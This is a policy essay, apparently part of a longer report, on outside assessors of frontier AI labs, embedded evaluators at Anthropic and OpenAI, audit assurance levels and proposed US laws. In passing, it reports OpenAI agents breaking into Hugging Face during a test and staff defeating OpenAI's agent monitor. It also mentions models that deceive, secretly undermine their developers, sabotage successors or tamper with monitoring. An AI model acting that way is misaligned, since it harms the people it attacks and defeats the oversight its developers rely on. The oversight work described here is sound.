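The most experienced outsiders work for small specialist groups. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a handful of these groups, most of them non-profits. The best known is METR, which tests what frontier models can do on their own and reviews developers' reports on risk. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

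Other groups have narrower specialities. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio works on biological threats. Commercial assessors include Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

Strict independence rules would shrink the supply of assessors. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company) shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI now uses Goodfire as an assessor, and Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion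 from OpenAI.

Accounting firms have far more staff who know how to check records and internal controls, and they did many of the first audits of online platforms in the EU. These firms would need to hire or contract specialists in frontier models. Security firms can test whether an outsider could steal model weights, an essential but small part of an assessment.

Government institutes are the other main source of expertise. CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model in November 2024. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they found that users could trick an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet into giving answers its safeguards should have blocked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests by the two institutes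 have exposed safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

| Kind of assessor | Best suited to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | Testing models and safeguards | Few staff, and little experience of auditing whole companies |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Checking records and internal controls | Few specialists in frontier models, and possible other business with developers |
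| Security firms | Testing the protection of model weights | Limited knowledge of other catastrophic risks |
| Government institutes | Weapons and cyber tests that need secret information | Lower pay than AI companies, and exposure to politics |

Some of the 2026 security incidents arose in misconfigured outside tests, so assessors need standards too. Attackers also target assessors. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. But an IVO would hold secrets from the largest developers, so it would need much stronger protection than a typical research group has.

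### What outsiders have been able to see

Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its tests and risks. Brundage and colleagues note that these documents often cite outside findings, some based on non-public information. Such outside tests give useful evidence about one model but seldom show how the company makes decisions.

Reviews of risk reports give assessors more access. For a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This access let METR compare Anthropic's published claims with some of the evidence behind them, though it still relied on Anthropic to supply that evidence.

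The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much harder assessors' work becomes after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated. OpenAI initially allowed them only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

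The three investigators had too much material to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. AI agents may still be the only practical way to search such a large record, but people need to check a random sample of what the agents dismissed as well as what they flagged. Otherwise the investigators can't estimate how much the agents missed.

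A small team can do better when the question is narrow. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In March, one METR employee also found several in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. Outsiders can therefore find problems the company has missed, but these results don't show what share of the problems the outsiders found.

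### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. This arrangement is attractive because an evaluator can follow a model through training instead of testing only the finished version.

The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for its assessors on 22 September included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable when a report would help an attacker, but it should have a fixed limit. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

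That month OpenAI also fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an assessor what is going wrong.

Anthropic was the first to give METR this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six-person team has company computers and office space, and can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

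Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier.

OpenAI named four assessors in November, each with a different job:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
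- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans to test its monitoring again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers watch training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

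Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. The evidence supports him, since OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

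Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a week, and OpenAI refuses to confirm this. If Apollo can't find the gap in the logs, it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, without saying what, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

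| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | IVO under the FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company gives access | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement | Legal duty |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed claims, models and periods | Framework, governance, and how the developer monitors and responds to risk |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it can't technically share, or whose release threatens security or intellectual property | Little, though it may impose narrow security limits |
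| What reaches the public | METR's findings, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain | A copy that the developer redacts |

An IVO would have a legal right to see more than either embedded team. But METR has better publication terms, since it writes its own public report and can openly challenge Anthropic's redactions. The FRONTIER Act could give IVOs the same publication rights in one sentence.

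Access also helps only if evaluators have time to use it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This is a fair objection to treating METR's work as an audit of all of Anthropic, but a weaker one to having six people answer a few well-chosen questions.

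As a rough estimate of the shortage, suppose five top-tier developers each need 12 specialists all year, twice the size of METR's team at Anthropic. That would take 60 people. If a dozen compliance audits each used three specialists for a quarter of the year, they would add the equivalent of nine full-time people, for a total of 69. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 people between them. Enough people probably have the right skills to fill the gap, but most of the likely candidates work for the companies that IVOs would assess.

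### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much trust an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on unverified statements from the company.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of a model and see some internal information about it | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
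| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents and staff | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
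| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking compliance with a treaty between rival governments. Its auditors would take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting companies' secrets and standardising methods. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that could sell such audits, which gives them a reason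 to be optimistic about feasibility, though they are also the people most likely to know which audits are feasible.

METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because it includes access to internal systems, documents and staff but not to model architecture. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to AAL-1 in length, although Transluce sees more internal material than an outsider who can only query a model. OpenAI says that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, which suggests that the standardisation AAL-2 needs is behind schedule.

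The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit could reach AAL-2 if the auditor used all the access that section 4(c) allows. One of the paper's examples of an AAL-2 conclusion is that a company followed its release rules for a particular model, and compliance auditors have to check this kind of claim. But the bill sets no level of assurance, so a developer could buy an audit closer to AAL-1.

The IVO's assessment would resemble AAL-3 in continuing from year to year, covering the company's governance as well as its models, and giving a public official the full report. But AAL-3 requires continuous automated monitoring, several accredited auditors, and payment from someone other than the examined company. The July text requires none of these, so an IVO would probably start near AAL-2. That level assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, which is a large assumption when an unfavourable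 finding could lead to an emergency order.

Even an honest company can mislead an auditor who examines the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose main product is well controlled while a riskier model runs elsewhere. Elm, the invented top-tier developer, might have strong filters on its public chatbot and almost none on a more capable model that its engineers use to write code. An auditor who examined only the chatbot could assess it correctly and still misjudge Elm as a whole. A small change in settings could also make a correct finding out of date, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings expire automatically when the conditions behind them change.

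The paper estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. The last figure is a plausible starting point. If an assessor costs $500,000 a year including overheads, a team of 12 would cost $6 million.

At these prices, cost is an even weaker reason for exemptions than the earlier illustration suggested. A $1 million yearly audit would equal 0.3% of the middle tier's minimum AI spending, compared with 6% for the $20 million check in that illustration.

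Funding assessment capacity is harder before the law creates customers for it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donations can support a few non-profits, and METR's $71 million would more than cover five $6 million assessments in a year, a total of $30 million. But much of METR's money will fund research, and donors may not want to subsidise a service that rich companies could buy.

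### An office with many duties and no budget

The FRONTIER Act does little to set up the office that would license IVOs. The July text mentions the office's creation only in the list of definitions, which lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security. The text authorises no money for the office, gives it no special power to hire experts, and lets it charge fees only for limited purposes. The Senate would not vote on the appointment, although it confirms Commerce's other under secretaries.

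The new official would have 180 days from enactment to write all the rules on frameworks and IVOs and to set up confidential channels for reporting incidents and risks. Suppose the Secretary takes 60 days to appoint someone, and the public gets 60 days to comment on draft rules, as agencies normally allow for complex ones. That leaves 60 days to hire staff, write the drafts, read the comments and publish the final rules.

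The office would probably miss the deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. If the framework rules were as late, auditors would start work while developers could still write vague promises. Late licensing rules would delay the IVOs themselves, and the EU's shortage of medical device assessors shows that such a delay can last a long time.

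The June draft had a more serious plan for the office. It gave most of these duties to CAISI, which already exists, and would have let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Khan estimates that the draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, enough for 200 specialists at $500,000 each if the office spent it on nothing else. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a spending bill, but the draft at least showed what its sponsors thought the work would cost.

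Congress can also fund the new office without naming a sum in the FRONTIER Act. But an office that begins with no staff, budget or hiring powers is unlikely to judge IVOs' methods well. Congress would be sensible to restore the June draft's funding and hiring rules, and to give the office a year to complete everything except the requirements for frameworks, which auditors need first.

### Should the government test models itself?

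Some legislators would rather have government do the testing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to certain models before release and after substantial changes. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing it.

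Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The point about clearances is strong, because an official who knows which steps in making a weapon most attackers fail at can judge a model's answers better than someone who has to guess, and the government can't share that knowledge widely.

Khan makes a different case for public assessors, based on the small number of companies. Governments license private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves. With roughly five frontier companies, officials might be able to start sooner than a new private industry, and they would not depend on fees from the companies. A licensing office also needs experts to judge the IVOs' plans, so licensing private assessors divides scarce experts between the regulator and several firms.

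The workload depends on how often companies change their models. If five companies each released four new models a year and each review took 30 days, the NSA would average fewer than two reviews under way at a time. If each company also made ten changes a year that counted as substantial, the average would be almost six. A well-staffed office could manage that, but several companies might release models in the same month.

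Pay is the most serious obstacle. Khan notes that special hiring powers can bring people into government faster but don't close the gap with salaries at AI companies. Like IVOs, a public office would also need limits on job moves, because many of its experts would come from AI companies. Running the tests would be fairly cheap, because it takes much less computing power than training a model.

Speed is a problem for any review that can delay a release. The American AI Security Act deals with this by letting a developer release the model if the government misses its deadline. Khan criticises a similar rule in OpenAI's June plan because it would remove the check just when officials were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Gottheimer's bill has an extension, but a developer could still release the model if the review was unfinished when the extension ended.

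A test before release also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model that the company is still using internally might also sabotage its successor. The NSA's review would cover some information about training and safety tests but would not show whether staff kept following the framework between releases.

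Government testing therefore can't replace the compliance audit, and accounting firms are better placed than intelligence agencies to check meeting minutes and deployment logs. Government testing is more credible as a replacement for the IVO. With enough money and the freedom to set its own salaries, a public team of about 60 could assess the five largest developers and hire groups such as METR or Apollo for particular tests. For that work, those groups would answer to the government instead of to the companies they examine.
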